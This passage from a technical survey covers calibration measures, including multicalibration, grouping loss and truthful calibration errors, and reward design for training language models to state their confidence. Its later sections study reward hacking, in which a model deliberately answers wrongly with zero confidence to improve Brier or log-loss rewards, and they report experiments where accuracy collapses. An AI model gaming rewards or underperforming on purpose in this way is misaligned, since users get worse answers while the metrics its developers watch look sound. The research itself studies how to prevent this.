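Multicalibrated forecasts are also useful for decisions whose costs the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose checking a model's answer costs an office 1, and an unchecked wrong answer costs it 4. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a right answer is below 0.75. The office checks only the hard questions if it uses A's reports, at an average cost of 0.70 per question, but checks every question if it uses B's, at a cost of 1 each. If an unchecked wrong answer cost only 1.5, the office would check nothing with either forecaster, at an average cost of 0.45 per question.

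*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) defines a single forecaster that serves many such losses. The definition starts with a set of losses and a set of comparison rules, which choose actions from a case's features. A forecaster is an omnipredictor if, for every loss, some rule that chooses actions from its reports alone does nearly as well as the best comparison rule for that loss.

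They prove that a forecaster multicalibrated with respect to the rules is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too sharply with the action. Multicalibration here means that among cases with the same report, a rule's action is nearly uncorrelated with the outcome. For cases that share a report p, the proof goes as follows:

1. Replace the rule's actions with two averages, one over the cases where the event happened and one over the rest. Since the loss is convex, this cannot raise the expected loss.
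2. The lack of correlation makes the two averages nearly equal, so the rule does little better than a single constant action.
3. A fraction p of these cases come true, so the best constant action is the one that someone who believed the report p would choose.

For B, the argument fails at step 2. The rule "check only the hard questions" leaves 64% of right answers unchecked but only 17% of wrong ones, so its action is correlated with the outcome.

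The guarantee covers only the listed rules, and Gopalan and colleagues show that it can fail for non-convex losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that covers such losses but requires ordinary calibration plus multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy compares the average report in each group with the frequency in that group, without checking each report level. In this theorem, the functions that serve as groups depend on both the losses and the rules.

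### Grouping loss

An evaluator may not know which groups a forecaster has merged. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates how much the true probability varies among cases with the same report. In its example, a calibrated model reports a cancer risk of 0.6 for a set of patients made up of two subgroups, one where everyone has cancer and one where only 20% do.

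Let f be the frequency of the event at a given report r, and p the true probability for a single case given its features. The expected Brier score is then the sum of three averages:

(r − f)² + (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

These are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The grouping loss is the additional resolution the forecaster could get from the features. It is 0.04 for B and zero for A and C.

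Since p is unknown for real cases, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss:

1. Sort the cases into bins by report.
2. Within each bin, use half the data to fit a decision tree that divides the cases into regions by their features.
3. Use the other half to measure the frequency of the event in each region, and calculate the variance of these frequencies within each bin.
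4. Subtract the variance expected from chance, and the variance that comes from putting different reports in one bin.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, and isotonic recalibration did not remove it. One network, ConvNeXt, had more grouping loss than calibration loss. On ordinary test photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that assigned questions to topics had grouping loss on topics absent from its fine-tuning data but showed no sign of it on familiar ones. A low estimate doesn't rule out grouping loss, because the tree may have missed the relevant regions. Lane adds that the method needs the cases' features, which an evaluator may not have.

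*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence. Confidence tended to be too low for answers about popular people and things and too high for answers about obscure ones.

### Which groups, and how much data?

For language models, an obvious way to form groups is by the question's topic. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model calibrated overall could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. Checking calibration within each topic would expose these errors, but not errors that cancel within a topic.

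Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, multicalibrated confidence in Qwen3-8B's answers by topic. Afterwards, computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The percentages imply that the less accurate group had only 34 answers, but a 40-point difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

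They then formed groups from the reasoning, using another language model to label features such as expressed uncertainty. The table gives Brier scores on new questions from four question sets:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
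| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the score by 4.5% to 15.0%. But Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can help only if they reveal errors that the existing groups miss, and even then an improvement is not guaranteed.

Each extra group also needs enough data. If a group contains 100 of 1,000 labeled cases and its reports spread evenly over ten levels, each level has about ten cases, so a frequency near 0.5 has a typical error of 0.16. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a minimum sample size that applies even when the number of groups is small. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), the number of cases needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a single base rate, it grows as about 1/ε², so halving the error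 takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration and four times as much for B's constant report.

With any list of non-overlapping groups, a forecaster can still pass by giving every member of a group that group's base rate. If the groups are "history" and "science", and each has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, B passes again. Hartline and colleagues' result that averaging all the reports never raises measured ECE also applies within a single group, so on a finite sample a truthful forecaster can still score worse than one who reports group averages.

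### Confidence that ignores new evidence

A language model's chance of answering a question correctly can change as it receives more evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (October 2026), Li, Shung and Stadie tested whether a model's confidence changes with that chance. They gave models the same problem with different subsets of the evidence, such as a patient's history with or without a biopsy. The model answered ten times for each subset, and its success rate was the fraction of answers that were right. Its confidence was the probability it gave, before answering, to "answer now" over "seek more information".

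Let e be confidence minus success for one subset of the evidence. Over all the subsets for one problem,

average of e² = (average of e)² + variance of e

The squared average measures the error in overall confidence on the problem. The variance measures the error in how confidence changes with evidence, and it is zero only if confidence and success always change by the same amount.

A forecaster who reports a problem's average success rate whatever the evidence has no error in overall confidence. This forecaster is calibrated, and would pass multicalibration with every problem as its own group, but still has response error. Li and colleagues write that calibration constrains only the error in overall confidence. Calibration doesn't force that error to zero, since a forecaster who reports the overall success rate for every problem is also calibrated.

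One of their cases is a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy can confirm. Applying the formula to the published figures for Qwen3.5-9B gives:

| Evidence | Success | Constant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, examination | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History, X-ray | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
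| History, X-ray, biopsy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| *Error in overall confidence* | | 0 | 0.151 | 0.007 |
| *Error in response to evidence* | | 0.112 | 0.104 | 0.015 |

Before training, the model's confidence responded to the evidence hardly better than a constant would.

The training method, SuffiCE, uses log loss to fit confidence to the success rates. Li and colleagues prove that the two errors together are at most half the amount by which expected log loss exceeds its minimum. Log loss, a strictly proper score, therefore limits both errors without a list of groups.

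The tests covered four models on two sets of medical cases, MIMIC and MedQA, and on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. SuffiCE lowered the average squared gap between confidence and success rate by 20% to 60%. Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method, achieved more than half of that improvement by itself in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Unlike Platt scaling, SuffiCE raised AUROC in every combination. It also raised the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success. For Qwen3.8-27B on MuSiQue, this correlation was 0.27 before training, 0.42 with Platt scaling and 0.72 with SuffiCE. The gains on MedQA were less certain. For Qwen3.5-4B, the correlation was 0.49 with Platt scaling and 0.52 with SuffiCE, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across three training runs.

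The trained confidence levels were also specific to the training dataset. After training on MedQA, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence separated successes from failures on MIMIC better than before, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.75. But the model succeeded much more often on MIMIC than on MedQA, so its confidence was too low, and its average squared error rose from 0.124 to 0.167.

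## Calibration measures that do not reward misreporting, from 2021

Stricter calibration conditions detect forecasters who merge groups, but on a finite sample a truthful forecaster can still score worse than one who reports group averages. Interest in this problem grew around 2021, when Foster and Hart, and separately Qiao and Valiant, pointed out that a forecaster can lower its ECE by choosing reports that offset its past errors. Researchers have since looked for measures that detect miscalibration without rewarding misreporting. Which measures do this depends on whether the forecaster issues all its reports at once or sees each outcome before issuing the next report.

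### Why averaging the reports lowers ECE

On the 500 easy and 500 hard questions described earlier, Forecaster A reports the true chances but has a higher expected ECE (0.014) than Forecaster B (0.010), who always reports 0.7.

Hartline and colleagues proved that replacing every report with the average of all the reports never raises the error. For ECE, let e be the sum of report minus outcome over A's easy questions, and h the same sum over the hard ones. A's ECE is (|e| + |h|)/1,000 and B's is |e + h|/1,000, which can't be larger. B's is strictly lower whenever e and h have opposite signs, which happens in about 45% of samples. The theorem also covers binned ECE, smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change to the reports that would make them calibrated.

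The difference is much larger in another example from the same paper, where the true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so a truthful forecaster never repeats a report. ECE compares each report with a single outcome of 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away. The truthful forecaster's ECE averages 0.48, however many cases there are. A constant report of 0.5 has an ECE of about 0.013 on 1,000 cases, and even a constant 0.55, which is miscalibrated, gets only about 0.05. Binning shrinks this difference but doesn't remove it, as in the earlier example of small training batches sorted into 15 bins.

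### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

Haghtalab and colleagues set out three requirements for a calibration measure. They consider a sequence of T events and measure total error, which ranges from 0 to T.

- **Completeness:** accurate forecasts get a small error. Reporting every outcome exactly gives zero. If the events are independent and all have the same chance, reporting that chance gives a total that grows more slowly than T.
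- **Soundness:** inaccurate forecasts get a large error. Reporting the opposite of every outcome, or the wrong constant chance, gives a total that grows in proportion to T.
- **Truthfulness:** reporting the true chances gives the lowest expected error, as defined earlier. In the approximate version, the truthful forecaster's error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable error, plus a fixed amount.

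Truthfulness is worthless by itself, since a measure that is always zero satisfies it perfectly.

Hartline and colleagues later strengthened the first two requirements. As the sample grows, the expected error must shrink to zero for every calibrated forecaster but for no miscalibrated one. They give an example of a measure that meets only the weaker requirements. It adds the squared gap between the average report and the overall success rate to the share of cases in which a report of exactly 0 or 1 was wrong. A forecaster who reported 0.5 for the easy questions and 0.9 for the hard ones would get an error of almost zero.

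Haghtalab and colleagues then checked the existing measures. These are some of their results for forecasts issued in sequence:

| Measure | Complete | Sound | Worst case found for truthful reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Yes | Yes | Truth gets order T, another strategy gets 0 |
| Smooth calibration error, distance to calibration, kernel error | Yes | Yes | Truth gets order √T, another strategy gets 0 |
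| Proper scoring rules | No | Yes | Truth is always best |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | Truth is within a constant factor of the best |

The √T gap comes from the earlier example, which repeats groups of a coin flip, a certain failure and a certain success. ECE can produce a larger gap because it treats nearly equal reports as unrelated. If every flip uses a coin with a slightly different bias, ECE compares each truthful report on a flip with a single outcome, which gives an error of about one half. A gap also arises for any independent events whose chances stay away from 0 and 1. The truthful forecaster's smooth calibration error then grows like √T, while some other strategy's error grows no faster than a power of log T.

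Proper scores fail on completeness because a calibrated forecaster's average score doesn't shrink toward zero. The evaluator can't subtract the unavoidable part, p(1 − p), because only the forecaster knows p. Subtracting r(1 − r), where r is the reported probability, gives truthful reports an expected score of zero but makes the score improper. A forecaster who believes 0.9 would do best by reporting 0.7, for an expected score of −0.08.

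### Counting a random half of the cases

The last row of the table is Haghtalab and colleagues' own measure, the subsampled smooth calibration error (SSCE). An evaluator flips a fair coin for each case to decide whether to include it, then computes the smooth calibration error on the included cases. SSCE is the average of this error over all possible sets of coin flips.

Random selection makes it harder to cancel earlier errors with false reports. In the earlier example of 100 coin flips followed by 200 certainties, a strategic forecaster uses a few false reports of 0.5 to reduce the total error from about 4 to zero. When each case has a half chance of counting, some of the original errors and some of the false reports drop out, so they no longer cancel exactly. The strategic forecaster's SSCE is about 2.1, compared with about 2.8 for the truthful forecaster.

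Misreporting still helps in this example, but the benefit is now limited. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a truthful forecaster's SSCE is always within a constant factor of the best strategy's, though the theorem does not specify the constant. They also show that a forecaster with no knowledge of the events can keep SSCE to order √T against any adversary, which is impossible for ECE.

### Limiting the losses of people who act on forecasts

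People who act on forecasts can still lose badly when the smooth calibration error is low, whether or not it is subsampled. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster reports 0.49 before each event that happens and 0.51 before each one that doesn't. Someone who bets on the likelier side loses every time, although always betting on the same side would have won half the bets. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.005 per event, because the measure gives the errors at 0.49 and 0.51 almost the same weight, so they nearly cancel.

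In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) looked for a truthful measure that also limits such losses. They call a measure decision-theoretic if it limits the regret of everyone who acts on the forecasts, up to a constant factor. Regret is how much more a person loses by following the forecasts than by following the best constant forecast in hindsight. The existing measure U-Calibration is the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule. It is decision-theoretic but not truthful, partly because it jumps when reports change slightly and partly because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

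No calibration measure can be complete, decision-theoretic and truthful on all sequences. Here, a measure is complete if reporting 50% on T fair coin flips gives an error of at most order √T. For any complete and decision-theoretic measure, there are sequences on which reporting the true probabilities gives an error of order T, while some other strategy gives an error of only order √T.

This conflict largely disappears if the true chances contain a little random noise. Qiao and Zhao propose step calibration error, which sums outcome minus report over all cases with a report of at most some threshold α, then takes the largest total, ignoring sign, over all thresholds. (ESD, one of the training penalties described earlier, squares and averages the same totals.) Step calibration error is about 0.26 per event in the betting example, so it detects the problem. The subsampled version is truthful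 to within a constant factor for independent events. With noisy chances it is also close to truthful for dependent events, and the guarantee weakens only slowly as the noise gets smaller.

### The averaged two-bin error

For a batch of independent cases, truthfulness can be exact. Hartline and colleagues prove this with a measure called the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. For T cases, it works as follows:

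1. Draw a boundary q at random between 0 and 1.
2. Put the cases with reports below q in one bin and the rest in the other.
3. In each bin, add up report minus outcome and square the total.
4. Add the two squares and divide by T².
5. Average the result over all possible values of q.

Splitting the cases at a random boundary exposes errors that cancel overall. The forecaster who swaps A's reports has an average error of zero, so using a single bin would not reveal the errors. But any boundary q between 0.5 and 0.9 separates the two reports, and the population ATB is 0.032.

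The proof that ATB is truthful uses the fact that variances of independent quantities add up. Fix a boundary, and take one of the two bins. The expected square of a random total is the square of its mean plus its variance. The outcomes are independent, so

expected (Σ(r − y))² = (Σ(r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p)

where the sums cover the cases in that bin. Adding the two bins gives a chance term of Σ p(1 − p) over all T cases, wherever the boundary falls. Therefore

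expected ATB = ATB with each outcome replaced by its true chance + Σ p(1 − p)/T²

The reports do not affect the last term. The first term is never negative, and it is zero when every report equals the true chance, so reporting the true chances minimizes expected ATB.

Ordinary squared ECE lacks this property because it divides each group's squared total by the size of the group. With 500 questions of each kind, chance adds 0.00034 to A's squared ECE and 0.00017 to B's, so A pays twice as much for having two groups. Under ATB the chance term is the same for everyone:

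| Forecaster | Error against true chances | Chance term | Expected ATB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.5) | 0 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| B (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| C (0.95, 0.60) | 0.00475 | 0.00017 | 0.00492 |

ATB is also sound and complete, even in the stronger sense, and it changes only gradually as reports change. An evaluator can compute it by sorting the reports and adding up the errors in order.

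Two reports r and r′ land in the same bin with probability 1 − |r − r′|, so ATB is the squared form of MMCE, the kernel penalty from 2018, with that probability as the kernel. The variance argument also works for the original kernel, so squared MMCE in its plain form is truthful for a batch too. MMCE itself is not, because of the square root. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two cases whose true chances are 25% and 75%. Expected ATB and expected squared MMCE are both 0.094, whether the forecaster reports the truth or 50% twice. Expected MMCE is 0.27 for the truth and 0.19 for the constant report. Taking the square root of ATB, to put it on the same scale as the probabilities, would make it untruthful as well.

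### What ATB pays for knowledge

A and B tie in the table because it is based on exactly 500 questions of each kind. If the evaluator draws the questions at random, the number of easy ones varies. Only A's reports vary with that number, so B's total is further off on average. Hartline and colleagues prove that a calibrated forecaster's expected ATB over random samples is its Brier score divided by T. For 1,000 questions, that is 0.00017 for A and 0.00021 for B.

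The difference is the variance of the true chances, 0.04, divided by T. Truthful reporting is now strictly better than any other policy, but the reward for it is tiny. A forecaster who perfectly separated the easy questions from the hard ones but set each report one percentage point too high would score 0.00025, worse than B.

A larger sample doesn't make A's lead in ATB easier to detect, because the average lead and its standard deviation shrink at the same rate. Over T questions, the lead averages 0.04/T, with a standard deviation of about 0.18/T. By Brier score, A's lead averages 0.04 at every sample size, with a sampling error of only about 0.005 for 1,000 questions.

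Any complete measure has this weakness, not just ATB. It must shrink to zero for every calibrated forecaster, including one who knows only the base rate, so it can't keep rewarding resolution as the sample grows.

### A truthful version of binned ECE

The variance argument holds for any number of bins and any method of choosing them that uses only the reports. Dividing by bin size does not affect it if all the bins have the same size. So binned ECE becomes truthful if the evaluator squares the gaps and uses bins with equal numbers of cases, breaking ties between reports at random.

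Random tie-breaking removes B's advantage by scattering its identical reports over ten bins of 100, like A's, so errors can no longer cancel within one large group. On the fixed set of 500 easy and 500 hard questions, the expected error is 0.0017 for A and about 0.0021 for B, whose bins contain uneven mixtures of easy and hard questions.

Over random samples, a calibrated forecaster's expected error is k/T times its Brier score, where k is the number of bins and T is the number of cases. Using more bins therefore gives a larger advantage to forecasters who know more, and with one case per bin the measure equals the Brier score. Hartline and colleagues suggest about T^(1/3) bins, or ten for 1,000 cases, which keeps the measure complete and sound.

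### More than two classes

In *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (later retitled *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*), Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025) extended the truthful binned error to classifiers with many classes. They proved that any truthful measure for yes-or-no outcomes stays truthful if the evaluator applies it to each class separately and averages the results.

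A truthful calibration measure can stop being truthful when it is applied only to the top class, as in most work on neural networks. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes, and in each case one class has a 90% chance and another has 10%. A truthful classifier names the likelier class and is right 90% of the time, so chance adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per case to its error. A classifier that gives every class 1% is right only 1% of the time, so chance adds only 0.0099, and its top-class error is about a ninth of the truthful classifier's. Averaged over all the classes, the error is 0.0018 for the truthful classifier and 0.0099 for the constant one. The top-class measure fails because the report also determines which class is scored, so a classifier can lower its error by naming a class that is almost certainly wrong and therefore easy to forecast.

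Lu and colleagues tested the measures on CIFAR-100 with six networks of increasing size. They saved versions of each network throughout training, applied temperature scaling to each version, and compared log loss with calibration error on 10,000 test images. Versions with lower log loss tended to have lower ordinary top-class ECE when it was computed with 2,000 bins, but higher ECE with 20 bins. Rankings by the truthful class-by-class error mostly matched rankings by log loss for both numbers of bins.

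This stability is useful to anyone who must choose a number of bins, but it is not evidence that the truthful error detects miscalibration better. Lu and colleagues prove that, for calibrated classifiers, the truthful error is a constant multiple of the Brier score. The networks were probably close to calibrated after temperature scaling, so their ranking by truthful error largely reflected accuracy and resolution.

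### No exact solution for forecasts in sequence

The proof for ATB requires the forecaster to make every report before seeing any outcome. In the sequence of 100 coin flips and 200 certain outcomes, the truthful forecaster's expected ATB is 25/300², or about 0.0003, and the strategic forecaster's is exactly zero.

In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no other complete and sound measure can avoid this problem completely. For any such measure and every large enough T, there is a sequence of T independent events on which some strategy has a lower expected error than truthful reporting. They note that Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related results the same year.

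The idea is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose n fair coin flips are followed by n certain successes. In rare cases, all n flips fail. A truthful forecaster then has n failures at 50% and n successes at 100%, which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps reporting 50% has n failures and n successes at 50%, which looks perfect. A measure that distinguishes calibrated records from miscalibrated ones gives the second record a better score, so a forecaster does better by being truthful except after that unlucky run, when they should keep reporting 50%.

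For measures that depend on order, the proof compares two ways of generating a record. In the calibrated way, every report is 50% and every event is a fair coin flip. In the miscalibrated way, the events are again fair flips, but each failure has a report of 50% and each success has a report of 100%. The argument then has four steps:

1. Make a series of T + 1 records. In record j, the first j cases follow the miscalibrated way and the rest follow the calibrated way.
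2. The last record has a higher expected error than the first, because the measure is complete and sound. So for some m, the error rises between record m − 1 and record m.
3. Those two records differ only when case m is a success, for which one has a report of 50% and the other 100%. So after some history of the first m − 1 cases, reporting 50% for a success gives a lower expected error than reporting 100%.
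4. Construct independent events for which truthful reporting can produce that history, event m is certain to happen, and all later events are fair flips. The forecaster gains by reporting 50% for event m after that history, and the truth otherwise.

The history in step 3 may be extremely rare, so the gain guaranteed by the theorem is small. For 100 events, it is about 3 × 10⁻³² times the difference in expected error between the two ways of generating a record. Some measures reward misreporting far more than this.

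A measure that is truthful even for dependent events cannot be both sound and complete, even under Haghtalab and colleagues' weaker versions of those two properties. Gokul and colleagues prove that when every event has a 60% chance, a truthful measure's expected error for always reporting 40% is at most 2.25 times its expected error for always reporting 60%. So if the error of the correct report shrinks to zero, the error of the wrong one does too.

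### Adding a small squared loss

Gokul and colleagues also show how to get extremely close to truthfulness. They start with a measure such as smooth calibration error, here averaged over the T events, and change it in two ways:

new measure = max(smooth calibration error − T^(−a), 0) + T^(−a) × Brier score

where a is a number between 0 and 1/2. The first change ignores any error below a threshold of T^(−a). For large T, chance alone almost never pushes a truthful forecaster above the threshold, so there is almost nothing to gain by repairing past errors.

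The threshold creates ties, because many forecasters get zero, including those who report only the base rate. The small Brier term breaks these ties in favor of truthful reports, as log loss does in training with a calibration penalty. It also guarantees that every strategy has some error, because each report comes before its outcome and no strategy can lower the expected Brier score below the average of p(1 − p). For large T, the truthful forecaster's expected error is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2a)/64) times the lowest possible. Both the threshold and the weight on the Brier score shrink to zero, so the measure is still complete and sound.

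With a = 1/4, the running example gives roughly these values:

| Forecaster | 10,000 questions | 1,000,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.5) | 0.0170 | 0.0054 |
| B (0.7, 0.7) | 0.0210 | 0.0066 |
| C (0.95, 0.60) | 0.0176 | 0.0490 |

For 10,000 questions the threshold is 0.1. C's smooth calibration error of 0.075 is below it, so the measure is a tenth of the Brier score and ranks C ahead of B. For a million questions the threshold drops to 0.032, and C ranks last because of its miscalibration. B's excess over A is 0.04 × T^(−1/4), which shrinks as the sample grows, but much more slowly than the 0.04/T excess under ATB. For 10,000 questions it is 1,000 times as large. Lowering a strengthens the guarantee of truthfulness and rewards knowledge more, but it also raises the threshold, so it takes more cases to detect the same miscalibration.

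## Training language models to state their confidence, 2022 to 2026

The measures in the previous section score a whole set of reports at once. When developers train a language model to state its confidence, an automatic checker usually marks each answer right or wrong, so the developers can reward each stated confidence separately with a proper score. Reporting the base rate for every answer then scores worse than reporting each answer's true probability of being correct. But the model also chooses the answers it states its confidence in, and some proper scores give it an incentive to answer wrongly.

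### One point minus the Brier score

In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using measured accuracy as the target. More recent methods use reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the most common algorithm in this work, the model writes several responses to a question, each response gets a reward, and training makes responses more likely if their reward is above the average for that question.

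The standard reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't depend on confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence q. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

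reward for a wrong answer = −q²

A right answer earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier, so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

This proves both parts of the theorem. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p. It then equals p², so the model maximizes it by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

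Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table compares RLCR with the standard reward alone, and with the standard reward plus a second model trained to predict which answers are right. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

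| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Standard reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the standard reward, the model's ECE equals its error rate, as it would if the model claimed certainty every time. RLCR lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model could achieve most of that improvement without telling right answers from wrong ones. A model with accuracy a that always reports a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.235 at 62.1% accuracy. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model's confidence became informative.

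When they trained on mathematics problems instead, RLCR and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10, but RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 and the second model's was 0.78. A short round of fine-tuning on 500 written analyses of what might be wrong with a solution raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but lowered accuracy on other kinds of question from 50.9% to 43.8%.

RLCR models write such an analysis before stating their confidence. Leaving it out raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the standard reward to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the analysis.

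### Answering wrongly on purpose

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model can control the outcome it is predicting, because it can choose to give a wrong answer. If the reward is the Brier score alone, with no point for a right answer, the model can score better by doing so. On a question it has a 50% chance of getting right, reporting 50% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.25, while giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence has a penalty of zero. Log loss creates the same incentive.

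Suppose Forecaster A in the running example starts to give a wrong answer to every hard question and states a confidence of 0 each time. Accuracy falls from 70% to 45%, but ECE stays at zero, the Brier score improves from 0.170 to 0.045, and AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.95. The confidence measures can't reveal the drop in accuracy, because the stated confidences are accurate even though more of the answers are wrong.

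Damani and colleagues point out that two earlier methods did not reward right answers. One, from 2024, used the Brier score as the reward, and the other, from 2025, used a version of log loss that limits the penalty.

Adding one point for a right answer doesn't always remove the incentive to answer wrong on purpose. Suppose a model has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence. If the reward subtracts twice the Brier score, the model's expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is below zero when p is less than 0.5. If the reward subtracts log loss, the expected reward is below zero when p is less than about 0.65. In both cases the model would do better on its hardest questions by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0, which earns a reward of zero.

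### Which rewards are safe?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

- More confidence increases the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
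- The best confidence to state is the true probability of being right.
- An honest model's expected reward rises with its probability of being right.

Their theorem reduces these conditions to a simple test. The first two hold if there is a positive function w(c) such that f rises at the rate (1 − c)w(c) and g falls at the rate c·w(c). If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward then changes with c at the rate

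p(1 − c)w(c) − (1 − p)c·w(c) = (p − c)w(c)

This is positive below p and negative above it, so the best report is p. As p increases, an honest model's expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), so the third condition requires that a right answer never earn less than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls as confidence increases, checking this at a confidence of 0 is enough.

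RLCR just passes, because at a confidence of 0 right and wrong answers both earn 0. The Brier score alone fails, since a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. A reward of one point for a right answer minus twice the Brier score fails by the same amount. Log loss fails at any weight because its penalty for a right answer at a confidence of 0 is infinite. Damani and colleagues had proved a similar condition for rewards that add a fixed bonus for a right answer to a proper score. Tan and colleagues also allow the bonus to vary with confidence.

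They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with each kind of reward. The table gives accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, and on the easy part of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
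| 1 point − Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| 1 point − 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 point − log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 point − 0.19 × log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

With twice the Brier score in the reward, accuracy fell by 16% on easy HotpotQA questions and by 54% on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that deliberately answers wrong when it is unlikely to be right. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the checker marks as wrong.

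The last reward is unsafe only at confidences below about 0.5%, and training with it hardly changed accuracy. Tan and colleagues suggest not allowing confidences that low during training. The more dangerous rewards did not always reduce accuracy much either. On the original HotpotQA, where the model had all the paragraphs, the reward of one point minus log loss gave 64.7% accuracy, compared with 65.7% when the reward depended only on right answers. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will learn to exploit these rewards.

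Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. A model trained with one non-hackable reward, a hybrid of the Brier score and log loss, scored only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems. The theorem describes the behavior that earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behavior.

If training stops before a model learns to give the best report, it can also leave a predictable bias. Some non-hackable rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Reporting the true probability maximizes the expected reward in every case, but Tan and colleagues found that trained models tended to make more of whichever error was penalized less.

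### The same reward from users' decisions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the RLCR reward from the decisions of people who use the answers. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a rejected answer earns 2t − 1, so rejecting pays more for cautious users. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average reward for a right answer with confidence q is

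q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)²

For a correct answer, the average is q + (q − q²) = 2q − q², where q comes from users who accept the answer and q − q² from those who reject it. For a wrong answer, users who accept contribute −q instead, so the average is −q + (q − q²) = −q². These averages equal the RLCR rewards for correct and wrong answers.

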